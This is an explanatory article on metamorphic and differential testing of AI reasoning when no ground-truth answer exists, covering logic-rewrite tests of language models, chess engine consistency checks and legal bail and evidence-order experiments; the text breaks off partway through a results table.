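# Metamorphic and differential testing of AI reasoning without ground-truth answers

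## What can be tested when nobody knows the right answer?

Metamorphic testing and differential testing are ways to look for errors in a system when nobody knows the correct output. In a metamorphic test, the tester gives the system two or more problems whose correct answers must be related in a known way, then checks whether the system's answers are related in that way. In a differential test, the tester gives the same problem to two systems, often an old version and a new one, and investigates the cases where they disagree. Both methods come from software engineering, where they were used to test compilers and numerical programs. Researchers now apply them to AI systems, which sometimes reach conclusions that nobody can mark right or wrong.

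On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts containing such conclusions, written largely by a model it had not released. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) counts 372 families of related results among them. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, reports that about 42% of the main results also had proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

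A day after releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The error invalidated a central argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two had borrowed. Accounts differ on who noticed. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's November article credits outside experts. Either way, whoever found the error had to check the mathematics itself, because open problems have no answer key.

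Checking a proof by reading it is slow and does not always work. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty manuscripts close to his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him, Infobae reports, and only one came with a formal check in Lean. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who turned to the paper on one of his favourite problems and could not make sense of it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. That is a reasonable guess about the batch, but it does not help a reader judge a particular manuscript.

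A developer's confidence in its model's answer is a poor substitute for knowing the right one. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten research-level problems in the First Proof challenge, and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. After experts reviewed the attempts, at least five looked likely to be correct, but one that OpenAI had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

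### Three ways of lacking the answer

The ground truth of a mathematical problem is its correct answer, which exists whether or not anyone can verify it. The 722 manuscripts have a ground truth, but people can't check it with reasonable effort. Formal proof lets people check more, but not everything. A Lean check establishes that the conclusion follows from the premises as someone encoded them, and mathematicians still have to examine the assumptions, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* points out about this release.

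Forecasts are different, because time will supply the answer. If an AI system puts the chance of a recession within three years at 20%, then in three years everybody will know whether the recession came. The trouble is that people who want to act on the forecast need to judge it now. (Even later, a single outcome says little about whether 20% was a good number, so the forecaster's record has to build up over many questions.)

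People disagree about some questions, such as whether a prison sentence was too harsh or whether a lie was excusable, and they may also dispute whether a ground truth exists. But people who disagree about an answer often agree about how two answers should be related, and a tester can check that relation. Suppose a system judges a sentence too harsh, then judges it fair when the tester changes only the defendant's name. Severe and lenient critics would each give both cases the same verdict, so every critic would disagree with the system on at least one of them. The tester can establish this without taking a side on the sentence. The argument works only if everyone accepts that the name is irrelevant, and people will dispute whether some other changes to a case are irrelevant.

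### The test oracle problem

Software engineers ran into this difficulty decades ago, with much simpler systems. They call any means of deciding whether an output is correct a test oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to work by William Howden in 1978. A calculator is easy to test because someone can do the sum by hand. But in 1982 Elaine Weyuker drew attention to programs she called non-testable, which people write to find an answer they don't already have. The test oracle problem is the lack of a practical way to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

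Even in route-finding, an answer can be hard to check. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. A tester can easily confirm that each leg of the proposed path exists. But to confirm that no shorter path exists, the tester would have to solve the problem again, using a method that also needs testing.

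Barr and colleagues treat ground truth as an ideal oracle, which always gives the right verdict but is unavailable in all but the most trivial cases. Testers can often build a partial oracle, which catches some wrong outputs and misses others. The crudest one checks for crashes, since a crash is never the right answer. Metamorphic and differential tests also provide partial oracles, and they can catch errors in output that looks correct.

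### Metamorphic testing: related problems, related answers

Testers usually took no further interest in a test once a program had passed it. Chen and colleagues saw this as a waste. They proposed assuming that the program still contained a fault and using each passed test to create new ones that might expose it.

The usual textbook illustration is the sine function. Take a program that computes sin(x) to a hundred significant figures, and run it on x = 1.234. Nobody knows offhand what the hundredth figure should be. But every angle obeys the identity

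sin(π − x) = sin(x),

so the tester runs the program a second time, on π − 1.234, which is about 1.908. The original problem is the source case and the variant made from it is the follow-up case. If the two outputs differ by more than rounding allows, the program has a fault, and the tester has learned this without knowing either sine.

The general form is short. Write f(x) for the correct answer to problem x. A metamorphic relation pairs a condition P on problems with a condition Q on answers, such that

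if P(x₁, x₂) holds, then Q(f(x₁), f(x₂)) holds.

The tester cannot compute f but can choose two problems that satisfy P, collect the system's answers s(x₁) and s(x₂), and check whether those answers satisfy Q. If they do not, the result is a violation. For the sine program, P is "x₂ equals π − x₁" and Q is "the answers are equal". The same scheme extends to three or more problems. For example, if the shortest path from c to a runs through b, then the shortest distances from c to b and from b to a must add up to the shortest distance from c to a.

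Metamorphic testing doesn't require numerical outputs or a check for equality. For example, a hotel search restricted to four-star hotels should return a subset of the unrestricted search's results, and a tester can check this without knowing how many hotels the city has.

Forecasting works in the same way. A tester can ask a forecaster for the probability that a football team survives the group stage of the World Cup and, separately, for the probability that it wins the cup. A team cannot win the cup without surviving the group stage, so the first probability must be at least as high as the second. Here P is "the second event cannot happen without the first" and Q is "the first probability is no lower". If a forecaster answers 20% for the group stage and 25% for the cup, the tester can identify the mistake before the tournament starts. Experimenters have separately tested whether AI systems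 that break such rules also forecast less accurately.

Metamorphic tests of AI reasoning are often called consistency checks. The name is harmless as long as it isn't taken to mean that the answers must always be the same. Sometimes a correct reasoner has to change its answer when the input changes, and a system that gives the same answer anyway fails the test.

### Differential testing: one problem, two systems

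The other method, differential testing, needs a second system but no knowledge of how problems are related. Its classic description, *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998), draws on several years of testing C compilers at Digital Equipment Corporation. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a machine can run. McKeeman's team generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's version printed something different from the others, the team had found a possible bug. Software then shortened the test program, typically from 500 or 600 lines to a few, so that a person could see what had gone wrong. One compiler, for instance, treated the constant 1.1 as false, although any nonzero number counts as true in C.

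Differential testing was attractive because machines could run millions of tests and people had to look only at the few that produced a difference. McKeeman also recommended it for replacing an old compiler with a new one, where it flags every result that differs from the old compiler's, "correct or not". In *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, Gulzar, Zhu and Han describe engineers at Google who, for similar reasons, run two versions of a program on the same input.

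Tests of an AI system compare whole reasoning procedures, each consisting of a model, its prompt, its reasoning settings and the software around it. Changing any one of these can change the conclusion.

A difference between two systems' outputs may point to a bug, but it doesn't prove there is one. The definition of C leaves some choices to the compiler, so two compilers can disagree and both be right, and McKeeman's team had to weed out such cases. Most of the real bugs were in the compilers that the team had brought in for comparison. A similar, informal comparison took place with the OpenAI manuscripts when a writer in Information Age asked ChatGPT about one of the high-profile results, and it dismissed the result as "a serious hallucination". The two AI systems disagreed, so at least one was wrong, but the disagreement alone gives no reason to believe ChatGPT over the manuscript.

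### Why a violation proves more than a pass

A valid metamorphic relation holds, by definition, among correct answers. If a system's answers break the relation, that proves at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody ever learns the correct answers.

A violated metamorphic relation shows that at least one of the answers is wrong, but not which one. Chen and colleagues give the example of a faulty program for solving systems of linear equations. Given three equations in three unknowns, the program finds the correct solution, which can be confirmed by substituting it back into the equations. The tester then swaps the second and third equations. This cannot change the solution, but the program now reports that there is none. The violation reveals a real fault in the program, but a tester who took it to mean that the original answer was wrong would have discarded a correct result.

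The proof also depends on the relation being valid. In a network of two-way streets, the shortest distance from x to y equals the shortest distance from y to x. This rule fails if some streets are one-way, so even a perfect route-finder would violate it, and the faulty test would produce a false report. The tester can prove the relation beforehand for the sine function or street networks, but this is much harder for problems stated in ordinary language, because a small change of wording may alter what the question means.

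Passing the test proves much less than failing it. Suppose a program replaces the sine with the formula 4x(π − x)/π². At x = 1.234 it returns about 0.954, but the true value is about 0.944. The program still passes the test above for every angle, because the formula gives the same answer for the source case, x, and the follow-up case, π − x. Testing a different identity, sin(−x) = −sin(x), would expose this fault, but some other faulty program will satisfy both identities. The football forecaster can also pass while being badly wrong, for example by giving a hopeless team a 90% chance of surviving the group stage and an 80% chance of winning the cup.

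Chen and colleagues noted the same asymmetry in program checkers, an older technique in which a second program inspects the output of the first. An output the checker rejects is definitely incorrect, but one it accepts may also be incorrect. Barr and colleagues call a test oracle complete if it accepts everything that is correct, and sound if it accepts only what is correct. A valid metamorphic relation gives an oracle that is complete but generally unsound.

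Differential tests follow the same logic, but they also require the problem to have exactly one right answer. Two procedures that give different answers then cannot both be right, though they can easily agree and both be wrong. For example, two of the three withdrawn manuscripts used a construction from the third, so their agreement with it was not independent evidence that the construction worked.

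Passing a test still makes an answer more credible if wrong answers often fail the test and right answers seldom do. How much more credible depends on those two rates.

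## How is a reasoning problem rewritten without changing its answer?

Testers have two main ways to rewrite a reasoning problem so that its answer should stay the same. They can edit the English directly, for example by replacing a word with a synonym. Or they can translate the problem into formal logic, change it by a rule that provably preserves the answer, and translate the result back. Logic-grounded metamorphic testing (LGMT) uses the second method. In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six language models this way, and each contradicted itself on at least a fifth of the pairs of problems.

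### Into logic and back

An LGMT problem consists of a few premises and a proposed conclusion. The correct answer is True if the premises guarantee the conclusion, False if they guarantee its opposite, and Unknown if they do neither. In one problem, two of the premises are that Lawton Park is a neighbourhood in Seattle and that Tom is a citizen of Lawton Park, and the conclusion is that Tom is a citizen of Washington. The correct answer is Unknown, because no premise connects Seattle with Washington and outside knowledge doesn't count.

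Zhou and colleagues explain their method with a simpler problem. Its premises are "All social media applications have chat features or video features" and "TikTok is a social media application". The proposed conclusion is "TikTok has chat features or video features", and the correct answer is True.

The problem goes into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. Let S(x) mean that x is a social media application, C(x) that x has chat features and V(x) that x has video features, and let t stand for TikTok. The two premises and the conclusion become

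∀x (S(x) → (C(x) ∨ V(x)))

S(t)

C(t) ∨ V(t)

where ∀x means "for every x", → means "if … then" and ∨ means "or". The rules below also use ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and ∃x for "there is at least one x".

Two formulas are equivalent if they are true in exactly the same situations. Write Γ for the premises, q for the conclusion, and Γ ⊨ q for "the premises guarantee the conclusion". If Γ′ is an equivalent version of the premises, then

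Γ ⊨ q if and only if Γ′ ⊨ q,

and the same holds with ¬q in place of q. So a correct reasoner must give both versions the same label, whichever label that is. This is the metamorphic relation that LGMT checks.

Software first applies a rule of equivalence to one of the formulas. A language model then translates the changed formula back into English. The tester gives the system under test the original and rewritten problems in separate queries, reads a label from each reply, and records a violation if the labels differ.

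The original formulas come from three collections of logic problems, FOLIO, LogicNLI and ProverQA, which supply each problem in both English and logic. A separate paper, *LGMT* (Zhou, Fang and Zheng, 2026), describes software that testers can use with their own problems. If a problem comes only in English, the software has a language model write the formulas and then checks that they are well formed, but a well-formed formula can still differ in meaning from the original sentence.

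When a language model translates the rewritten problem back into English, it may simplify the text, and dropping a pointless clause would undo the rewrite. The software therefore marks the statements that changed and sends only those to the model, with instructions not to simplify them, reorder their quantifiers or draw any conclusions. All the other sentences keep their original wording.

Users can also add their own relations. The software tries a new relation on five sample problems and uses Z3, a theorem prover, to check that each rewritten version is equivalent to its source. It rejects the relation if any applicable sample fails. Z3 works on formulas, so this check can't catch mistakes in the English.

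### Four ways to rewrite one problem

LGMT has twenty relations in four families. Ten of them change the form of a single formula. One of these removes an implication:

φ → ψ becomes ¬φ ∨ ψ.

"If it rains, the match is off" is false in only one situation, when it rains and the match goes ahead. "Either it doesn't rain or the match is off" is false in that situation and no other, so for the purposes of first-order logic the two statements are equivalent. The same rule turns the first premise of the TikTok problem into

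∀x (¬S(x) ∨ C(x) ∨ V(x)),

or, in English, "Every application either is not a social media application or has chat features or video features." The second premise and the conclusion don't change.

This small change can alter a model's answer. Zhou and colleagues give an example of a longer problem containing the same rule about social media applications. A model correctly answered "Unknown", but it answered "No" after they rewrote only that rule by removing the implication.

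Other formula-level relations include De Morgan's laws, which turn ¬(φ ∧ ψ) into ¬φ ∨ ¬ψ, and the rule that turns ¬∀x φ into ∃x ¬φ, so that "not every application has video features" becomes "at least one application has no video features". Zhou and colleagues prove that six of the ten formula-level relations, applied in a fixed order, bring any formula into a standard layout, with the quantifiers at the front and each "not" attached to a statement that has no further logical structure. The proof does not show whether tests built from these six relations would expose every kind of reasoning error.

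The symbol family has two relations, which rename objects and properties. Applied together to the TikTok problem, they give the premises "All objects with property P have property Q or property R" and "Object a has property P", and the conclusion "Object a has property Q or property R." The answer doesn't change, because whether a conclusion follows from its premises depends only on their pattern, and renaming preserves it. The sentences themselves are not equivalent to the originals, since they are no longer about TikTok. Renaming also prevents a system from using what it already knows about TikTok, such as its video features, to reach the correct answer.

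Five relations reorganise the premises. The first reverses their order, so that the problem begins "TikTok is a social media application", and the second repeats that sentence. A third joins two premises and adds the result to the list, as in "All social media applications have chat features or video features, and TikTok is a social media application". A fourth splits such a joint premise in two, and a fifth adds an irrelevant premise. The fifth needs some caution. Any conclusion that follows from the original premises still follows after another is added, but if the new premise turns out to be relevant, it can change an answer from Unknown to True or False.

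The remaining three relations rewrite the conclusion. One adds a false alternative, so the conclusion becomes "TikTok has chat features or video features, or five times five equals one." An "or" statement with a false second half is true exactly when its first half is true, so the answer should stay the same. Another relation joins the conclusion to a true statement with "and", and the third puts two negations in front of it.

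### How often the answers changed

Zhou and colleagues applied the relations to the three collections and obtained 76,298 candidate pairs of problems, too many to run on several models. They randomly sampled up to 200 pairs for each relation, for a total of 3,091. They did not test one of the twenty relations, a rule for removing parts of a formula that are always true or always false, because no problem was suitable for it.

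Of the 3,091 pairs, 2,673 came from FOLIO, 325 from ProverQA and only 93 from LogicNLI, although LogicNLI had contributed 4,245 source problems. The results therefore mostly reflect performance on FOLIO.

In the main experiment, each model had to reason step by step before answering and received no worked examples. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the fewest violations, in 20.84% of pairs, followed by o4-mini (22.06%), DeepSeek Chat (24.72%), Llama 3.3 70B (25.43%), GPT-5.2 (26.76%) and DeepSeek Reasoner (29.44%). Newer models have since come out, and these figures may not hold for them.

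Accuracy did not reliably predict consistency. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 73.34% and 73.53% on the original problems, but GPT-5.2 gave inconsistent answers noticeably more often. Training for reasoning did not reliably predict consistency either. Of the two models that Zhou and colleagues classed as reasoning models, o4-mini had the second-lowest violation rate and DeepSeek Reasoner had the highest.

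The kind of rewrite made a larger difference than the choice of model:

| What the rewrite changes | Relations | Pairs | Violations, all models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | 3 | 600 | 33.78% | 26.33% (o4-mini) | 40.17% (DeepSeek Reasoner) |
| Symbols | 2 | 400 | 33.06% | 27.75% (o4-mini) | 36.50% (DeepSeek Reasoner) |
| Formulas | 10 | 1,091 | 24.81% | 21.36% (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) | 27.86% (DeepSeek Reasoner) |
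| Premises | 5 | 1,000 | 16.33% | 10.60% (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) | 21.90% (DeepSeek Reasoner) |

All six models had their two highest inconsistency rates on rewritten conclusions and renamed symbols, and their lowest on reorganised premises. A model's overall rate therefore depends on the mix of relations the tester chooses. If Zhou and colleagues had included more reorganised premises and fewer renamed symbols, every model would have looked more consistent.

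These collections come with correct labels, so in this experiment it was possible to find out which answers in the violating pairs were wrong. GPT-5.2 violated the relation in 26.76% of pairs. In 16.50% of pairs it answered the original correctly and the rewritten version incorrectly, which leaves 10.26% in which the original answer was the wrong one. The same subtraction for the other models shows that the original answer was wrong in between 38% and 49% of each model's violations. A tester who assumed that the strange new wording had caused the mistake, and kept the original answer, would often have kept the wrong one. (Pairs in which a model gave the same wrong label twice are not among the violations.)

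Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar words and phrasing instead of the logical structure. The high rate for renamed symbols fits that explanation, since renaming removes the familiar words. But the families also differ in how much of the English has to be rewritten. Reordering the premises leaves every sentence intact, whereas after a property is renamed, the translator must redo every sentence that mentions it, with results such as "x bears relation Pre3 to labeledData". Some of the extra violations may come from hard-to-read prose or translation mistakes.

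The amount of new text can't fully explain why some relations are violated more often than others. Among the five premise relations, joining two premises had the highest violation rate, 22.17%, compared with 14.83% for simple reordering. Joining requires a newly written sentence, but splitting a premise in two also requires new sentences, and it had the lowest rate, 13.92%.

### Rewriting in ordinary language

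Most metamorphic tests of language models edit a problem's English wording rather than its logical formulas. This works for far more kinds of problem, because few real questions come with formulas. The risk is semantic drift, an unintended change of meaning.

Replacing a word with a more general one can change the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues give an example with the premise "My car has four wheels" and the conclusion "I own a car." A model judged that the conclusion follows. They then replaced "car" with "vehicle" only in the premise. A vehicle with four wheels might be a quad bike, so the conclusion no longer follows, and the model correctly changed its answer to Unknown. A test that treated the two words as interchangeable would wrongly report an error, since the model had reasoned correctly both times.

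Whether a substitution is safe also depends on what the system produces. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that labels film reviews as positive, neutral or negative. Changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" shouldn't affect the label. If the program instead gives a numerical score, "excellent" may deserve a higher one, and a test that requires equal scores will falsely report errors.

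In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) measured how often this happens in practice. They collected 191 relations from 44 earlier papers and built a tool, LLMorph, that implements 36 of them. The relations range from adding typing errors to paraphrasing a whole text. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2 on answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and identifying how two things named in a text are related. In 18% of about 561,000 test runs, the model's answers violated the relation being tested.

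Some edits, such as adding extra spaces, clearly leave the question unchanged. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o received a sentence defining a cirque as the area where a glacier forms, and had to name geological features formed by glaciers. It answered "unknown", which was correct because a cirque is where the glacier comes from. After the tool inserted extra spaces into the text, GPT-4o answered "cirque".

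Many other violations were spurious. The researchers read 967 violations by hand and judged 62% to be genuine, so about 38% were false reports. They took equal numbers from each combination of model, task and relation so that a few error-prone relations wouldn't dominate the sample. The 38% is therefore an average over kinds of test and may differ from the share among all the violations in the study. In their later paper, Cho and colleagues reported that the false-report rate ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

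The most common cause was a bad rewrite. One relation misspells a word on the assumption that a reader will still understand it. Applied to "What is the capital of Chile?", it turned "capital" into "apitpul", which is so garbled that failing to recognise it is hardly a fault in the model. In other cases, the relation required a different answer, but the edit had changed too little to justify one. Hermes 2 carried out the more complicated rewrites, and the researchers made only preliminary checks of its work.

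Comparing the answers caused further false reports. LLMorph decided whether two free-text answers meant the same thing by scoring their similarity with a smaller language model and applying a cut-off. In the question-answering task, 31% of the false reports arose because this method failed to match "unknown" with another way of saying the same thing. Other false reports arose because a question had more than one right answer. A model asked how Charles II was related to Charles I might answer "son" one time and "successor" the next, and both are true. Tasks with a fixed set of labels, such as LGMT's True, False and Unknown, avoid this problem because the labels are easy to compare.

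A violation that recurs when the tester repeats the test may still be a false report. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 violating tests nine times. In 62% of them the violation appeared in at least six of the ten runs, and in 28% it appeared in all ten. But among the violations they had checked by hand, only 21% of the genuine ones appeared in every run, compared with 46% of those caused by a bad rewrite. This makes sense, because a question whose meaning has changed will keep getting a different answer.

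### How many of LGMT's violations are genuine?

Zhou and colleagues report a false-report rate of 1.38% for LGMT. The rate for LLMorph is 38%, but the two figures come from very different kinds of checking, so the gap between them may overstate the improvement. Some improvement is likely, because a rule of logic can't replace "car" with "vehicle".

Zhou and colleagues took a random sample of 360 violations from the 4,613 that the six models had produced. GPT-5.4 first judged whether each rewritten problem had the same meaning as its formula, and flagged 54 as doubtful. People then examined those 54 and found that the meaning had changed in four. The audit also found one case in which the software had misread a model's answer, which makes five false reports in 360.

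People did not check the other 306 rewrites for drift. Any faulty rewrite that GPT-5.4 missed among them counts as sound, so the reported rate is closer to a minimum than to an estimate. If 5% of these unflagged cases were faulty, there would be about 15 more false reports, and the rate would rise to between 5% and 6%. GPT-5.4 flagged rewrites readily, since about nine in ten of its flags were false alarms, but that doesn't show how many faulty ones it missed. A person would have to read a sample of the unflagged cases to find out.

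A more serious limitation is that the audit compared each rewritten problem only with its formula. It did not check whether the formula matched the original English. If it didn't match, the rewritten problem would differ in meaning from the original and still pass the audit.

This appears to have happened in an example that Zhou and colleagues present as a typical failure. In the original problem, one premise is that a text summarisation model "is trained with machine learning algorithms", and the other premises rule out the alternatives to supervised learning, which are unsupervised and reinforcement learning. The conclusion is that the model is trained with supervised learning. The language model under test answered True, matching the benchmark label. After the properties were given meaningless names, it answered Unknown, on the ground that the premises don't guarantee that anything of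 the required kind exists.

The second answer is correct. The formula turns the premise about training into a conditional: for every x, if the summarising model is trained with x, then x is a machine learning algorithm. This would be true even if the model had been trained with nothing, just as "every unicorn in this field is white" is true of a field without unicorns. The other premises in the rewritten problem are also conditionals, so all the premises could be true while the conclusion, that the model is trained with at least one supervised method, was false. The original English rules this out, because something trained with algorithms was trained with at least one. So the two problems have different correct answers, and the language model got both right.

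Semantic drift occurred when the English was translated into logic. The changed answer is better evidence of this drift than of the model's reliance on familiar words, which is how Zhou and colleagues interpret it. The audit would not have caught the drift, because the rewritten text faithfully expresses its formula. The checking step in the released software, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, also compares the text with its formula, so it would miss the drift too. One example can't show how common such faults are, but the 1.38% figure doesn't include them.

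The false alternative "five times five equals one" raises a similar difficulty. It is False in the formula, but in English it is a claim about arithmetic, which the premises of a problem about TikTok don't mention. Suppose the premises refute the original conclusion, making the correct label False. A system that used ordinary knowledge would reject the arithmetic and answer False again. A system that relied strictly on the premises, as the Seattle problem requires, might say that they leave the second half of the "or" open and answer Unknown. This relation had the highest violation rate, 37.50% across the six models and 53% for DeepSeek Reasoner. Some of those violations may reflect an unclear rule about outside knowledge.

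Most of LGMT's violations may still be genuine. Reversing the order of two premises involves no translation, yet it produced violations in 14.83% of pairs. In each of those pairs, the model must have given at least one wrong answer, unless the software misread a reply.

The cause of those wrong answers is less certain, because the experiment has no repeat-run baseline, a measure of how often a model changes its answer to the identical problem. Zhou and colleagues turned off random word selection for four of the six models, but that setting wasn't available for the two reasoning models. Zheng and colleagues point out that a model's output can vary even with this randomness turned off. If a model changed its label on 5% of exact repeats, about a third of a 14.83% violation rate could arise without any sensitivity to the order of the premises.

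## What do such checks find in chess, law and moral judgment?

A violation proves that a system made a mistake only if the metamorphic relation holds. In chess, the rules guarantee that certain pairs of positions have the same value. In law, the relations are norms, such as that an extra crime on a defendant's record shouldn't help the defendant get bail. In moral judgment, people disagree about which relations hold, so they may also disagree about whether a violation is a contradiction or a defensible distinction.

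### Chess: the rules guarantee the relation

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that plays better than any human. It gives each position a value from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the player to move should win, 0 means a draw and −1 means a loss, assuming that both sides play as well as possible. Its wins show that it is strong, but no person can say whether 0.3 was the right value for a complicated position.

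Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela with four relations that an amateur can verify. If a player has only one legal move, making it can't change who is winning, so the value should stay the same after adjusting for the change of turn. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change the value. In any position, if White and Black swap setups and turns, the player to move should have the same prospects. Playing Leela's recommended move should leave the value almost unchanged, though the researchers allowed a little drift because the outcome becomes less uncertain as the game goes on.

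For three of the checks, the researchers used 400,000 positions from master-level games. The rotation and reflection checks needed positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so the researchers generated 200,000 artificial ones. They tried seven random symmetries on each and recorded the largest difference in value. Leela examined 400 nodes, or possible future positions, before giving each value. The table shows how often its values for equivalent positions differed by more than a given amount.

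| Check | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Players swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Leela usually agreed with itself, but about 180 of the pawnless positions produced a difference of more than 0.5. The tester can tell how bad this is without knowing the true value v. If Leela gives two equivalent positions the values a and b, then

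|a − v| + |b − v| ≥ |a − b|,

so at least one of the values is off by half the difference or more. In the most striking examples, rotating the board or swapping the players changed Leela's estimate of the winning chances by up to 69 percentage points.

The high rates in the top row don't prove that rotation is the best way to find faults. The rotation check kept the largest of several differences for each position, and its artificial positions may be harder for a program that learned from whole games.

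In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended moving a rook. After that move its estimate fell to 0%, because White could force a quick mate. Fluri and colleagues conclude that at least one of the two estimates must be wrong. That follows for the other three relations, but here both estimates could be right if Black had a better move, in which case Leela's mistake was recommending the rook move.

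### Looking harder for contradictions

More search made Leela more consistent, but slowly. When Fluri and colleagues let it examine 3,200 nodes instead of 400, the number of failures fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. Their plot of failures against search was nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales, which means that failures are roughly proportional to N^(−k), where N is the number of nodes. The measured drop gives a k between about 0.53 and 0.91. If that trend continued, cutting failures by 99% would take roughly 160 to 6,000 times as much search.

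A particular contradiction can still disappear quickly as a program searches deeper. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) recounts an exchange about Stockfish, another leading chess program. Méndez and colleagues had found that it valued symmetric versions of a position differently. Martin and colleagues reproduced this when Stockfish looked ten single moves ahead, but found it much more consistent with deeper searches, positions from real games and other versions of the program. They report that for each position, the differences vanish beyond a certain depth. This is compatible with Leela's slow improvement if some positions need far more depth than others.

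Fluri and colleagues also ran their four checks on two versions of Stockfish, one that evaluates positions with a neural network and one that uses rules written by human experts. Most differences were 0.25 or less, and both versions failed every check on some positions. (The two programs arrive at their values differently, so nobody should compare their failure rates directly.)

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare failures, so the researchers also used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the positions that produce the largest contradictions, alters and recombines them, and repeats the process. With Leela set to 1,600 nodes, random sampling found differences above 0.5 in 0.05% of positions, while three runs of the genetic algorithm found them in 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.3%. Fluri and colleagues report that the algorithm found up to nine times as many failures overall. The gain was limited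 to large contradictions, as the share of positions with a difference above 0.05 fell from 15% to about 9%.

A directed search of this kind shows that serious failures exist and can be found. It can't show how often they occur in ordinary use, because it looks for the worst positions. The rate under random sampling matters more for a program that plays casual games, but less if an opponent can choose the positions, because the opponent could then exploit any failure that a search can find, however rare.

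One chess player objected that the experiment rested on a false premise because nobody had shown Leela to be superhuman with so little search. He guessed that at these settings it played somewhere between a strong amateur and a grandmaster. His own copy resolved one of the published contradictions after about 12,000 nodes, which took a few seconds. One of the paper's authors replied with rough rating estimates for a 2021 version of Leela, about 3,000 with 100 nodes and 3,300 with 1,000. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) gives the rating of Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, as 2,839. After a private exchange, the critic conceded that Leela was almost certainly superhuman with several hundred to 1,600 nodes, though probably not with a single node.

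### Law: the relation is a norm

Judges disagree about bail, and the outcome can't always show who was right, because nobody can observe whether a suspect kept in jail would have reoffended if released. Fluri and colleagues therefore tested whether a system would treat a suspect better for having a worse record. They took 1,560 real suspects from data collected by the news organisation ProPublica and made ten variants of each, changing only the charge, between a misdemeanour and a felony, or the number of earlier crimes.

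They gave these records to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI has since replaced, and asked whether to grant bail. In 78 of the 1,560 cases, or 5%, the model denied bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was worse. Fluri and colleagues suspect that the rate was this low because each record contained only a few facts, so the model could apply a simple rule. Such a rule can be consistent but still unjust, since a system that denied bail to everyone would never fail this test.

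The relation is secure only because the question is about bail. If a system only had to predict who will reoffend, people charged with a felony might reoffend less often than people charged with petty theft, and an accurate predictor would then rate them as the lower risk. The change of answer is objectionable because it violates the principle that a worse record shouldn't earn better treatment. That principle is about fairness and could hold whatever the statistics showed. Fluri and colleagues borrowed their prompts from earlier studies of reoffending, so a model could conceivably have confused deciding bail with predicting reoffending.

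Their other legal experiment used a small language model they had trained to predict whether a case involved a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. The model was built on LEGAL-BERT, from 2020, and is also far behind current systems. They selected 500 cases, had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase one fact in each, and checked by hand that the meaning had not changed. When they chose the fact at random, the prediction flipped only in cases where the model's predicted probability of a violation was already close to 50%.

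They then used the model's internal weights to find the fact it weighted most heavily, and paraphrased that fact. Half of the cases where the model had originally predicted no violation of the Convention now flipped, while only 7% flipped in the other direction. As in chess, the researchers found far more contradictions once they stopped choosing at random. They acknowledge that they may have missed some paraphrases that changed the meaning, and such changes are more likely to matter when the paraphrased fact decides the case.

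### The order of the evidence

Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, tested newer models on a norm that lawyers would find hard to reject, that judgments of guilt should depend on the evidence and not on the order in which it is read. They used six real but simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one passage suggesting guilt and another suggesting innocence. The model rated the defendant from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In some trials it gave only a final rating, and in others it also gave one after reading the first passage.

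Each model completed 720 trials. An earlier study gave the same cases to about 120 people in Poland, including judges, prosecutors, defence attorneys and people with no legal background. The table gives the average final rating.

| Who judged | Ratings given | Incriminating passage first | Incriminating passage last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Two | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
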